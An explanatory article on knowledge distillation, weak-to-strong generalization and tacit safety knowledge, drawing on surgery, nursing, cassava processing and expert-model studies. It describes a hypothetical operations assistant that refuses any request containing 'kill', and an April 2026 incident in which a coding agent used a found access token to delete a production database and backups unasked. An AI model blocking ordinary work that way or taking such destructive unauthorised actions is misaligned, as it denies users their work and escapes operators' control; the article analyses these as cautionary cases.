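# Surpassing a Flawed Teacher Without Losing Its Tacit Safety Knowledge

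## What is the problem with learning from a teacher you mean to outperform?

In machine learning, a *student* is a model that learns from the outputs of a *teacher*, which can be another model or a person. *Distillation* means training the student to reproduce those outputs, or the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible output. Engineers use it mostly to save money, since a small student can often do much of what a large teacher does and costs much less to run.

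Developers sometimes want a student that is faster or more accurate than its teacher, so the student has to depart from the teacher somewhere. Some of what the teacher does is error, which the student should drop. But some of it prevents rare and serious harm, for reasons the teacher has never written down and perhaps could not. A student that drops both the errors and the safeguards will look better than its teacher on almost any ordinary day.

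### The distillation loss

Training works by pushing down a number, the *loss*. For distillation the usual loss is a weighted sum of the student's error on the true labels and its divergence from the teacher:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl[-\log s(y)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t \,\|\, s)$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $s(a)$ and $t(a)$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to an answer $a$, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is large when the student gives the true answer a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise:

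$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_a t(a)\,\log\frac{t(a)}{s(a)}$$

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed the weighted sum and reported the best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the teacher. It wrote the teacher term as a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy. The student cannot change that entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used the weighted form for language models, with an optional extra term for stability. Dropping the true labels ($\lambda = 1$) gave results statistically similar to the best setting. In practice, then, the student learns mostly from the teacher term,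 although only the true-label term contains information about where the teacher is wrong.

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities, and not just its answers, learns which things resemble each other. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained only on the true labels made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74.

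They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they raised the student's built-in bias towards answering "3", it still classified 98.6% of the test threes correctly. So a student can learn about a missing case from the cases that remain, although making this correction required knowing that the threes were missing.

Many of the teacher's probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by dividing the network's raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before converting the scores to probabilities. This helps with unlikely answers to common questions, but not with questions that rarely come up.

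Suppose, for example, that a teacher reading an ambiguous log file stops work 30% of the time and otherwise carries on, while the student stops only 1% of the time. The divergence is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.99)$, or about 0.78. If such a log turns up once in 2,000 steps, this difference adds about 0.0004 to the average loss. A trivial mismatch on a routine choice that comes up at every step, with the teacher splitting 60–40 and the student 50–50, adds about 0.02, roughly fifty times as much.

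The penalty also depends on the direction of the divergence. Swapping $t$ and $s$ in the formula gives *reverse* KL, which lowers the penalty for the same neglected precaution from 0.78 to 0.31. Reverse KL averages over the student's own choices, so, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes, it leaves out options that the teacher favours and the student never tries. A student trained this way can lose an occasional precaution with little penalty.

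A student that trains only on its teacher's work also sees few of the situations its own mistakes would create. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution never passes through that mistake, so it doesn't show how to continue. Recordings of a careful operator have the same gap, because they contain few situations such as a half-deleted database. *On-policy distillation*, in which the student produces the text or actions and the teacher scores them step by step, fills some of the gap, though Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after a student's error.

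### When the student is stronger than the teacher

In the usual case the teacher is the stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed the ranks, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those labels. Then they trained the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

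$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues found roughly that value on language tasks when a GPT-2-level teacher trained GPT-4. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised PGR to nearly 0.8, but results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. We need some theory to explain how a student can outperform its teacher and which of the teacher's errors it inherits.

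A strong student could have learned to copy the weak teacher's mistakes, since it is trained to imitate the teacher. A high PGR is good evidence that it did not, but calculating PGR requires correct labels. These exist for sentiment classification, but nobody keeps a list of which database changes needed a backup first.

An engineer also can't assume that disagreement with the teacher signals a problem, because the student may be better. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates *fidelity*, how well a student matches its teacher's predictions, from *generalization*, how well it predicts unseen data of the same kind. Students often failed to match a teacher that they had the capacity to match exactly, and when teacher and student had equal capacity, lower fidelity accompanied better generalization. When the teachers were large ensembles, however, fidelity and accuracy rose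 together. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

### Tacit knowledge and protective behaviour

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that shows in what someone does but that they have not stated and often cannot state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot say how.

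Imitation is a reasonable way to acquire tacit knowledge. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in the 1980s, one of its software developers, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers built the twist into the machine. They could find out whether it mattered by baking another loaf, but that kind of test does not carry over to safety.

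A *protective behaviour* is something the teacher does, or refrains from doing, that lowers the chance of a rare serious harm, usually at a small cost on ordinary cases. Suppose that it costs $c$ each time and lowers the chance of a harm of size $H$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$. On average it pays for itself when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,H > c$$

A cautious teacher can be slow, hesitant and quick to refuse without changing $p_0$, and then its caution has only drawbacks. Accuracy is also a separate matter, because it averages over mostly ordinary cases, and a teacher with mediocre accuracy may still be very good at avoiding the one mistake that matters.

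Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, similarly argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score and still differ in how well its confidence tracks its accuracy, or in when it declines to answer. Wang proposes measuring each such capability on the inputs where it matters. For refusals, that means checking for both requests wrongly refused and requests wrongly granted, because counting refusals only measures the student's style, not whether it refuses the right requests. Wang also accepts that some teacher behaviours should not be passed on to the student.

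### An assistant that runs servers

Take a software-operations assistant, a system that changes databases and restarts services for a company. As a teacher it has four habits:

- (a) It takes a snapshot, a restorable copy, before every database change.
- (b) It edits files by a slow routine, purely out of habit.
- (c) It declines any task containing the word "kill".
- (d) It stops when the logs look odd, without saying why.

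Snapshots are protective, and anyone can explain why. The editing routine has no effect on safety. Refusing "kill" prevents almost no harm, though it looks like a safety measure. On most servers `kill` is the everyday command for ending a program, so the refusals block ordinary work. Stopping at odd logs is the tacit case, since we assume here that the assistant is picking up real signs of trouble that it cannot put into words.

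If a student is trained on this assistant's work and scored on speed and success, the scoring rewards it for dropping all four behaviors. The snapshot and the editing routine take time, and a refusal and an unexplained stop each count as a task not done. The refusal and the stop also look much the same in the training data, because in both cases the assistant receives a request and does not carry it out.

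Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. When the score replaces the true-label term, a high $\lambda$ makes the student keep all four habits, including the useless ones. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the student first drop the habits that reduce its score most, and an unexplained stop reduces the score as much as a silly refusal does.

The example is invented, but a real case occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Nobody had told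 the agent to delete anything. It found an access token on the user's machine and ran a deletion command as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used carried it out immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists significant data loss, while Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered everything. Abdelwahab also observes that a human knows "production" and "staging" are different even when the interface treats them alike. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions that agents from several other vendors took on live systems, and notes that as users approve fewer steps by hand, the agent's judgment becomes the only check.

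### What 500 tasks can show

Suppose a snapshot takes 2 minutes, and 1 database change in 2,000 fails in a way that takes 100 hours (6,000 minutes) to fix without a snapshot but almost no time with one. Taking a snapshot before every change then saves about 3 minutes per change on average, for a net gain of about 1 minute.

If the student practises on 500 tasks with one database change in each, the chance that no change fails is $0.9995^{500}$, about 78%. In that case, a student that skips every snapshot finishes 1,000 minutes sooner with a perfect success rate. In the other 22% of cases, at least one change fails and the student ends up at least 5,000 minutes behind. Averaged over many training runs, skipping snapshots loses 500 minutes per run. But an engineer usually sees only one run, and there is a 78% chance that skipping snapshots saves time in that run.

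A run without failures is also weak evidence about how common failures are. If the true rate were 1 in 4,000, a 2-minute snapshot would save only 1.5 minutes on average, so it wouldn't be worth taking. At that rate, 500 changes would pass without a failure 88% of the time, compared with 78% at the original rate, so a clean run hardly helps the engineer tell whether snapshots are worthwhile. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at the original rate, the engineer needs about 6,000 changes.

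The teacher's own records don't show the 100 hours either, because it took a snapshot every time, so any failure appears as a short restore. If the score counts only the share of tasks that succeed, a student that suffers the full disaster loses just 0.05 percentage points over 2,000 tasks, the same as for one failed restart.

If the slow editing routine also takes 2 minutes per task, dropping it saves 1,000 minutes over 500 tasks without affecting success. Dropping the snapshots usually produces exactly the same figures, so ordinary performance data seldom show which departures from the teacher are improvements and which remove a safeguard.

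## What do human experts know about safety that they cannot say?

If performance data can't show which of a teacher's habits are safeguards, an engineer can ask the teacher. Researchers have questioned surgeons, nurses and firefighters in this way for decades. They have found that experts leave a great deal unsaid even when they try to be thorough, and that patient questioning recovers some of it.

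### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to trainees with little experience of it. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision. They then compared the recordings with a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, given as 14 in some parts of the paper and 16 in others.

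| Share described while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decision points | 43% | 25% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared how three expert surgeons taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, with a reference list of 46 steps. Three more surgeons helped establish what belonged on the list. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge (10 of 14 items), 51% of the actions (14 of 27) and 73% of the decisions (3.6 of 5). They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. The figure for decisions is based on only 15 possible omissions, five for each teacher.

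Both studies come from the same university. In the colonoscopy study, a single analyst built the lists from interviews with the same three surgeons, so other experts might not have accepted every item. The surgeons may also have been able to describe what they left out, since teachers skip things that seem obvious or would overload a beginner. To allow for this, Sullivan and colleagues asked the surgeons afterwards to go through the procedure again and add whatever they had missed, but the accounts were still incomplete.

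The 2014 study tested this more directly. In interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer prompted them. They could therefore put some of the missing knowledge into words when asked the right question, but the average surgeon still left out a third of the steps.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps in experts' teaching to practice, which makes a skill automatic. The steps run together and experts stop attending to them, so they work faster but teach less well. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, clinical teachers recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and may fill in the rest with faulty assumptions. A student model that learns from an expert's written instructions could therefore miss steps and learn wrong reasons. One that learns from recordings of the expert at work gets the steps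 but not the reasons.

### How to get some of it back

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues and decisions behind skilled work. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe how they ran one for the cricothyrotomy:

1. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, the main steps, when to operate and when not to. For each decision they asked which conditions favour which alternative.
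2. They turned each transcript into an ordered document and sent it back to the surgeon concerned for correction.
3. They merged the six corrected documents into one and sent that to all six surgeons for another round.
4. They picked out the critical decisions, combined them with the actions into a checklist, and had the surgeons review it.
5. They wrote a lecture, an instructor's script and a practice aid from the checklist.

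They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to these materials or to the usual course. When the participants operated on a dummy, the group given the materials averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the other group 15.14. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test, so the gain was in doing the procedure rather than answering questions about it. One of the interviewed surgeons taught the group given the materials, which may account for part of the gain.

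The work is slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of a single procedure took about 30 hours.

Asking experts how a procedure goes in general works best for steps they can list when prompted. For cues they have never put into words, interviewers often use the *critical decision method*, which starts from a particular case. *Designing for implementation*, a study of how hospital trauma staff screen for partner violence, used this method to ask staff which cues they recognised in critical or unusual cases, how they read the situation, and how they departed from routine.

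The best-known result comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a life-threatening infection in a baby before the blood test came back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied these nurses, who at first couldn't say how they did it. By going through specific incidents with them, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague later confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme around them.

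It also helps to interview people who are not yet experts. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method with 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five who had only one to three years in intensive care. What both groups mention probably comes from common training, so what only the nominated experts mention is more likely to come from experience.

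Interviews about incidents miss precautions that work well enough to prevent an incident. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* avoided this problem by asking anaesthesia staff to reflect on charts of busy but ordinary operations.

### Recognition, and when to trust it

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein began studying why competent people can be unable to explain their decisions, working with the commanders of firefighting crews. These commanders usually came up with only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to narrow each decision down to two and compare them. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, and a plausible action came to mind. They imagined carrying it out, went ahead if it seemed to work, altered it if it didn't, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix the first.

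On this account, the commander made no comparison and so has none to report. The decision depended mostly on recognising the situation, which happens without deliberate effort. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. That is too many for anyone to write down in practice, even if each could be put into words.

Recognition can be wrong. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting confident intuitions that proved worthless, including some of his own from when he assessed candidates for officer training. He and Klein expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The first is a regular environment, where observable cues reliably predict what happens next. A burning building very likely shows early signs that it will collapse, while public information is very unlikely to show where a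 share price is heading. The second is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. In one story, an early-twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself, and the resulting cases seemed to confirm his predictions.

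The expert's own confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a judgment is right. A good record on related work isn't enough evidence either, since auditors who are expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable may do much less well at detecting signs of fraud. So an engineer would have to check the two conditions separately for each kind of judgment the teacher makes.

Rare accidents fail the second condition almost by definition. Suppose a surgeon performs 200 operations a year for 20 years, or 4,000 operations. A fatal complication occurs once in 10,000 operations, or once in 20,000 if the surgeon takes a certain precaution. The chance of retiring without having seen the complication is 67% for a surgeon who never takes the precaution and 82% for one who always does. Neither would learn much about the precaution from a whole career. But 1,000 such surgeons would see about 400 deaths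 without the precaution and about 200 with it, a difference the profession as a whole could notice.

Nurses and fire commanders can learn from experience partly because the events they deal with are less rare. A neonatal nurse, for example, sees many sick babies. They also get feedback whether or not they act on a warning. A commander who pulls the crew out still sees whether the roof falls in, and a nurse who raises the alarm still gets the blood test. But when the server assistant stops work because the logs look odd, nobody learns what would have happened next. When a precaution prevents the event that would have shown it was needed, even a long career is weak evidence of skill.

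### Practices that no practitioner can justify

A group can hold safety knowledge that none of its members has. The standard example is cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. *The Secret of Our Success*, by Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* includes long extracts from the book. The Tukanoans scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

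Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, but not chronic poisoning, which takes years to appear and can cause goitre, paralysis of the legs and neurological damage. Henrich imagines a mother who examines the procedure critically, concludes that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and finds a shorter way to do that. She has improved on her teachers by every test available to her, but her family falls ill years or decades later.

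Henrich concludes that people survive by trusting such traditions over their own judgment. Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin suspected a simpler explanation and wrote to Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they report her reply that the final wait gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often remarked on how well a particular woman made it. The laborious early steps have an obvious purpose, and the last one takes time but little effort, so the Tukanoans may not need blind faith to complete the process. Mercier and Morin accept that people could like sour bread because they grew up with it.

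This is a good objection to Henrich's account of why the practice survives, but it does less to weaken the point that matters for a student model. If Mercier and Morin are right, the cooks have a reason for the last step, but not the one that makes it a safeguard. Someone who asked them, wrote down "improves the flavour", and replaced the step with a quicker way to make bread taste sour would remove the safeguard with the cooks' approval.

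A reader of the post added a case from the physician Hans Rosling. In 1981, after a terrible harvest, farmers in a district where he worked sold their processed cassava at record prices and came home so hungry that they ate the roots raw. An outbreak of paralysis followed. Everyone there had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, so nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Mercier replied that this was probably acute poisoning, which people can trace to its cause more easily than the slow kind.

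Physicists also have trouble putting what they know about their equipment into words. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, first made in Canada. He found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even researchers with working lasers didn't know which features mattered. In one case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant.

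Collins gives another example in a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Builders who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they could get their own lasers to work without knowing what the frame was for.

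One laboratory also passed on a needless precaution, while others were leaving out details that mattered. It supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a second group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well.

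Some of the silence was deliberate. The universities were competing, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Knowledge withheld on purpose isn't tacit, but it looks much the same to the person asking.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on unwritten judgment that the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented" if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the design work to be straightforward. In a piece for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

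A classified warhead material codenamed Fogbank later provided something close to a test of the idea. The United States closed the plant that made it after finishing the last W76 warhead in 1989, and decided in 2000 to start production again. Most of the people who had made it were no longer available; the responsible agency said it had lost them to retirement, in an account carried by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Their successors rebuilt the process from historical records in a modern plant. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the new process gave a purer product that did not work as intended because the warhead needed one of the old impurities. The engineers had to revise the process to put the impurity back, and it did not pass certification until 2008.

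The laser and Fogbank cases are about getting something to work, not preventing accidents. People eventually solved both problems because they could see that the laser didn't fire and that the material fell short of what the warhead needed. The cook who shortens the cassava recipe sees no such sign of failure for years.

### Reasons to doubt inherited practice

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019) showed in the laboratory that a practice can improve without anyone understanding why. Volunteers took turns adjusting weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster over successive turns, but the volunteers' understanding of why did not improve. Letting people pass on written theories didn't speed up the improvement. The theories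 were mostly simplistic, and they narrowed what the next person tried.

That partly supports Henrich. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that a second experiment with the same set-up found that understanding did help. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the volunteers had all learned basic physics at school and were working on a screen, which is very different from making a bow or tracking game. For safety, the more serious limitation is that the wheel gives a speed after every run, so people can see straight away what works and copy it. When a harm is rare, that kind of selection needs many people over a long time, some of whom have to get hurt.

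Imitation also preserves useless practices. In experiments on *overimitation*, volunteers who watch someone open a puzzle box copy even the plainly unnecessary actions. According to Henrich, people do this when they are alone, and even after the experimenter has told them to leave out irrelevant actions. They do it more when the person they are copying is older or more prestigious. This disposition would preserve the steps that make cassava safe to eat, but it would also preserve pointless rituals. A practice's survival is therefore some evidence that it does no great harm, but much weaker evidence that it does any good.

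The norms of a profession can also gradually become unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had damaged some of them, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and found grounds to accept it, and the accepted level of damage rose. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A model trained in 1985 on those engineers' decisions would have learned from qualified, conscientious people that damaged seals were acceptable.

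The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They couldn't quantify their concern when asked, and their managers overruled them. Their concern was correct, and their written norms had become unsafe.

Medicine offers the best evidence on how often established practice holds up, because doctors sometimes test it. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. About 40% of the articles that tested an established practice found it no better than what it had replaced or than doing less, and a similar share upheld it. Some of the practices that failed had looked like safeguards. For example, intensive-care units kept patients' blood sugar within a tight range until a large trial in 2009 found that more patients died that way.

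The 40% figure probably overstates the problem, since researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts. The figure is also weak evidence about precautions against very rare events, which an ordinary trial is too small to detect. Still, trained people who saw patients every day backed the practices counted in that 40%, and an engineer who kept every habit of an expert teacher would keep many like them.

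### Where unspoken safeguards are likely to be

Some kinds of behaviour deserve more suspicion of hidden value than others.

Stopping rules are a good example. After the cricothyrotomy course, Campbell and colleagues asked trainees to rate their confidence in 14 parts of the task from 0 to 10. The biggest gap by far was in recognising when not to operate. Trainees taught from the expert interviews averaged 9.00 and the others 5.14, compared with 9.00 and 8.24 for making the incisions. The ordinary lecture had also covered the reasons not to operate. The ratings measure confidence, not skill, and the group sizes in the results table don't match those in the text, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But it makes sense that it would be hard to learn when to stop from ordinary teaching, since a demonstration shows an expert going ahead.

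Redundant checks look like waste. The cricothyrotomy checklist has the surgeon look for carbon dioxide coming back through the tube, which shows that the tube is in the airway, and then confirm its placement separately. On most patients the second check adds nothing, so a student scored on speed would drop it, as it would the snapshots. Redundancy can also make people complacent. The shuttle's booster joints had a second ring behind the first, and engineers cited the second ring as a reason to tolerate damage to the first.

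An unused safety margin can also look like waste. During a colonoscopy, the surgeon must decide how hard to push the instrument without causing harm, and experienced surgeons presumably judge this by feel. But the example of the laser electrodes is a reason not to assume that every margin reflects sound judgment.

The options experts avoid are even harder to find, because they leave nothing in the record. If a fire commander considers only one plan, neither a transcript nor a recording will contain the plans the commander has learned from experience to avoid. An interviewer can ask why the commander didn't go in through the back, but only if the interviewer has thought of that option.

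Experts can also tell when a situation is abnormal. Kahneman and Klein count this ability among the marks of real expertise, and they distinguish it from knowing whether one's own judgment is sound, which people do badly. An expert who senses that something is off is detecting a break in a familiar pattern, but their explanation of what is wrong may be a guess. So when the server assistant halts at a strange log and gives a poor reason, or none, the stop may still be justified.

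## When does a model of an expert beat the expert, and what does it drop?

When experts can't explain their decisions, a researcher can still fit a formula to those decisions. In *judgmental bootstrapping* (unrelated to the statistical resampling method), the researcher lists the facts the expert had in each past case, called *cues*, and uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best predicts the expert's decisions. The weighted sum then replaces the expert. The formula is a student trained only on its teacher's answers, without being given the correct ones, yet it is usually slightly more accurate than the teacher.

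Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea of modeling an expert to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who suggested using linear models to work out how corn judges think.

### Where the gain comes from

Psychologists explain the gain with the *lens model equation*, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. Take two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the expert's judgments and the other predicting what actually happened. If every quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, then

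$$\text{judgment} = R_s\,\hat{J} + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;u \qquad\quad \text{outcome} = R_e\,\hat{O} + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;v$$

Here $\hat{J}$ and $\hat{O}$ are the two weighted sums of cues, and $u$ and $v$ are whatever the weighted sums leave unexplained. The expert's accuracy $r$ is the correlation between judgment and outcome, which is the average of their product. Multiplying the two expressions gives four terms. Two of them average to zero, because what a regression leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of its cues. The other two give

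$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of cues predicts the outcome.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of cues predicts the expert's judgments. Researchers call it consistency.
- $G$ is the correlation between $\hat{J}$ and $\hat{O}$, or how closely the expert's weighting of the cues matches the right one.
- $C$ is the correlation between $u$ and $v$. It is positive when the expert tends to depart from their own usual weighting in the right direction, either because they know something the cues miss or because they combine the cues in a way no weighted sum can.

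The model of the expert is $\hat{J}$. It applies the expert's weights the same way every time, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the second term drops to 0, and the model's accuracy is $G R_e$.

Suppose $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.7$ and $R_s = 0.8$. The model scores $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The expert's first term is $0.63 \times 0.8 = 0.504$, and the second term is about $0.43C$. The expert loses to the model with a score of about 0.55 when $C = 0.1$, but wins with about 0.68 when $C = 0.4$. They tie when $C$ is about 0.29.

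A more consistent expert needs less of this extra knowledge to match the model. If $R_s$ rises to 0.95, the two tie at a $C$ of about 0.14.

"Consistency" is a misleading name for $R_s$, because $R_s$ falls when the expert is tired or distracted and also when the expert responds to something real that isn't among the cues. The regression puts both kinds of variation into $u$, which the model drops.

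### What the first tests found

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Each psychologist's model was therefore a set of 11 weights. The correct answers were the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the ratings from models of those psychologists correlated 0.31. Of the models, 86% beat the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better than their psychologist.

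The small average gain is the net result of two larger, opposing effects. The typical psychologist had $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. With these values, the equation gives a gain of about 0.07 from perfect consistency and a loss of about 0.05 from the discarded knowledge. In one of the seven groups of patients, $C$ averaged 0.19 and the psychologists beat their models by 0.07.

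The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, higher than that of a model of a typical psychologist. Averaging cancels most random errors, so there was little inconsistency left for a model to remove, and a model of the averaged ratings scored slightly lower, at 0.33.

Neither method removes an error that the experts share. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the value of a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

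Suppose an engineer bootstrapped the server assistant by fitting a regression that predicts, from the wording of each request, whether the assistant would go ahead. The model would refuse any request containing "kill", because the assistant always does. It would not stop at odd logs, because nothing in the wording predicts those stops and the regression treats them as noise. If the engineer also copied the assistant's fixed routines, the slow editing and the snapshots would both remain. Of the four habits, only stopping at odd logs, the tacit safeguard, would be lost.

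### How much of the expert is in the model?

In 1972 the psychologist Robyn Dawes withdrew his own explanation for these results with the words "I was wrong". He had proposed a year earlier that the model distils the expert's principles and leaves out the expert's inconsistency. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes what changed his mind. He had a research assistant generate weights at random, keeping only their direction, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They made 10,000 random models for each set of data and compared their average accuracy with that of the judges, the models of the judges, a model that weighted every cue equally, and a regression fitted to the true outcomes.

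| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
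| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the model of the judge every time, and random weights beat it in three of the five rows. Some of the numbers are shaky. For example, the admissions committee's 0.19 in the fourth row comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. But if random weights do about as well as an expert's weights, the model's success isn't good evidence that it has captured the expert's skill. Dawes was still reluctant to give up the idea that the model distils something from the expert.

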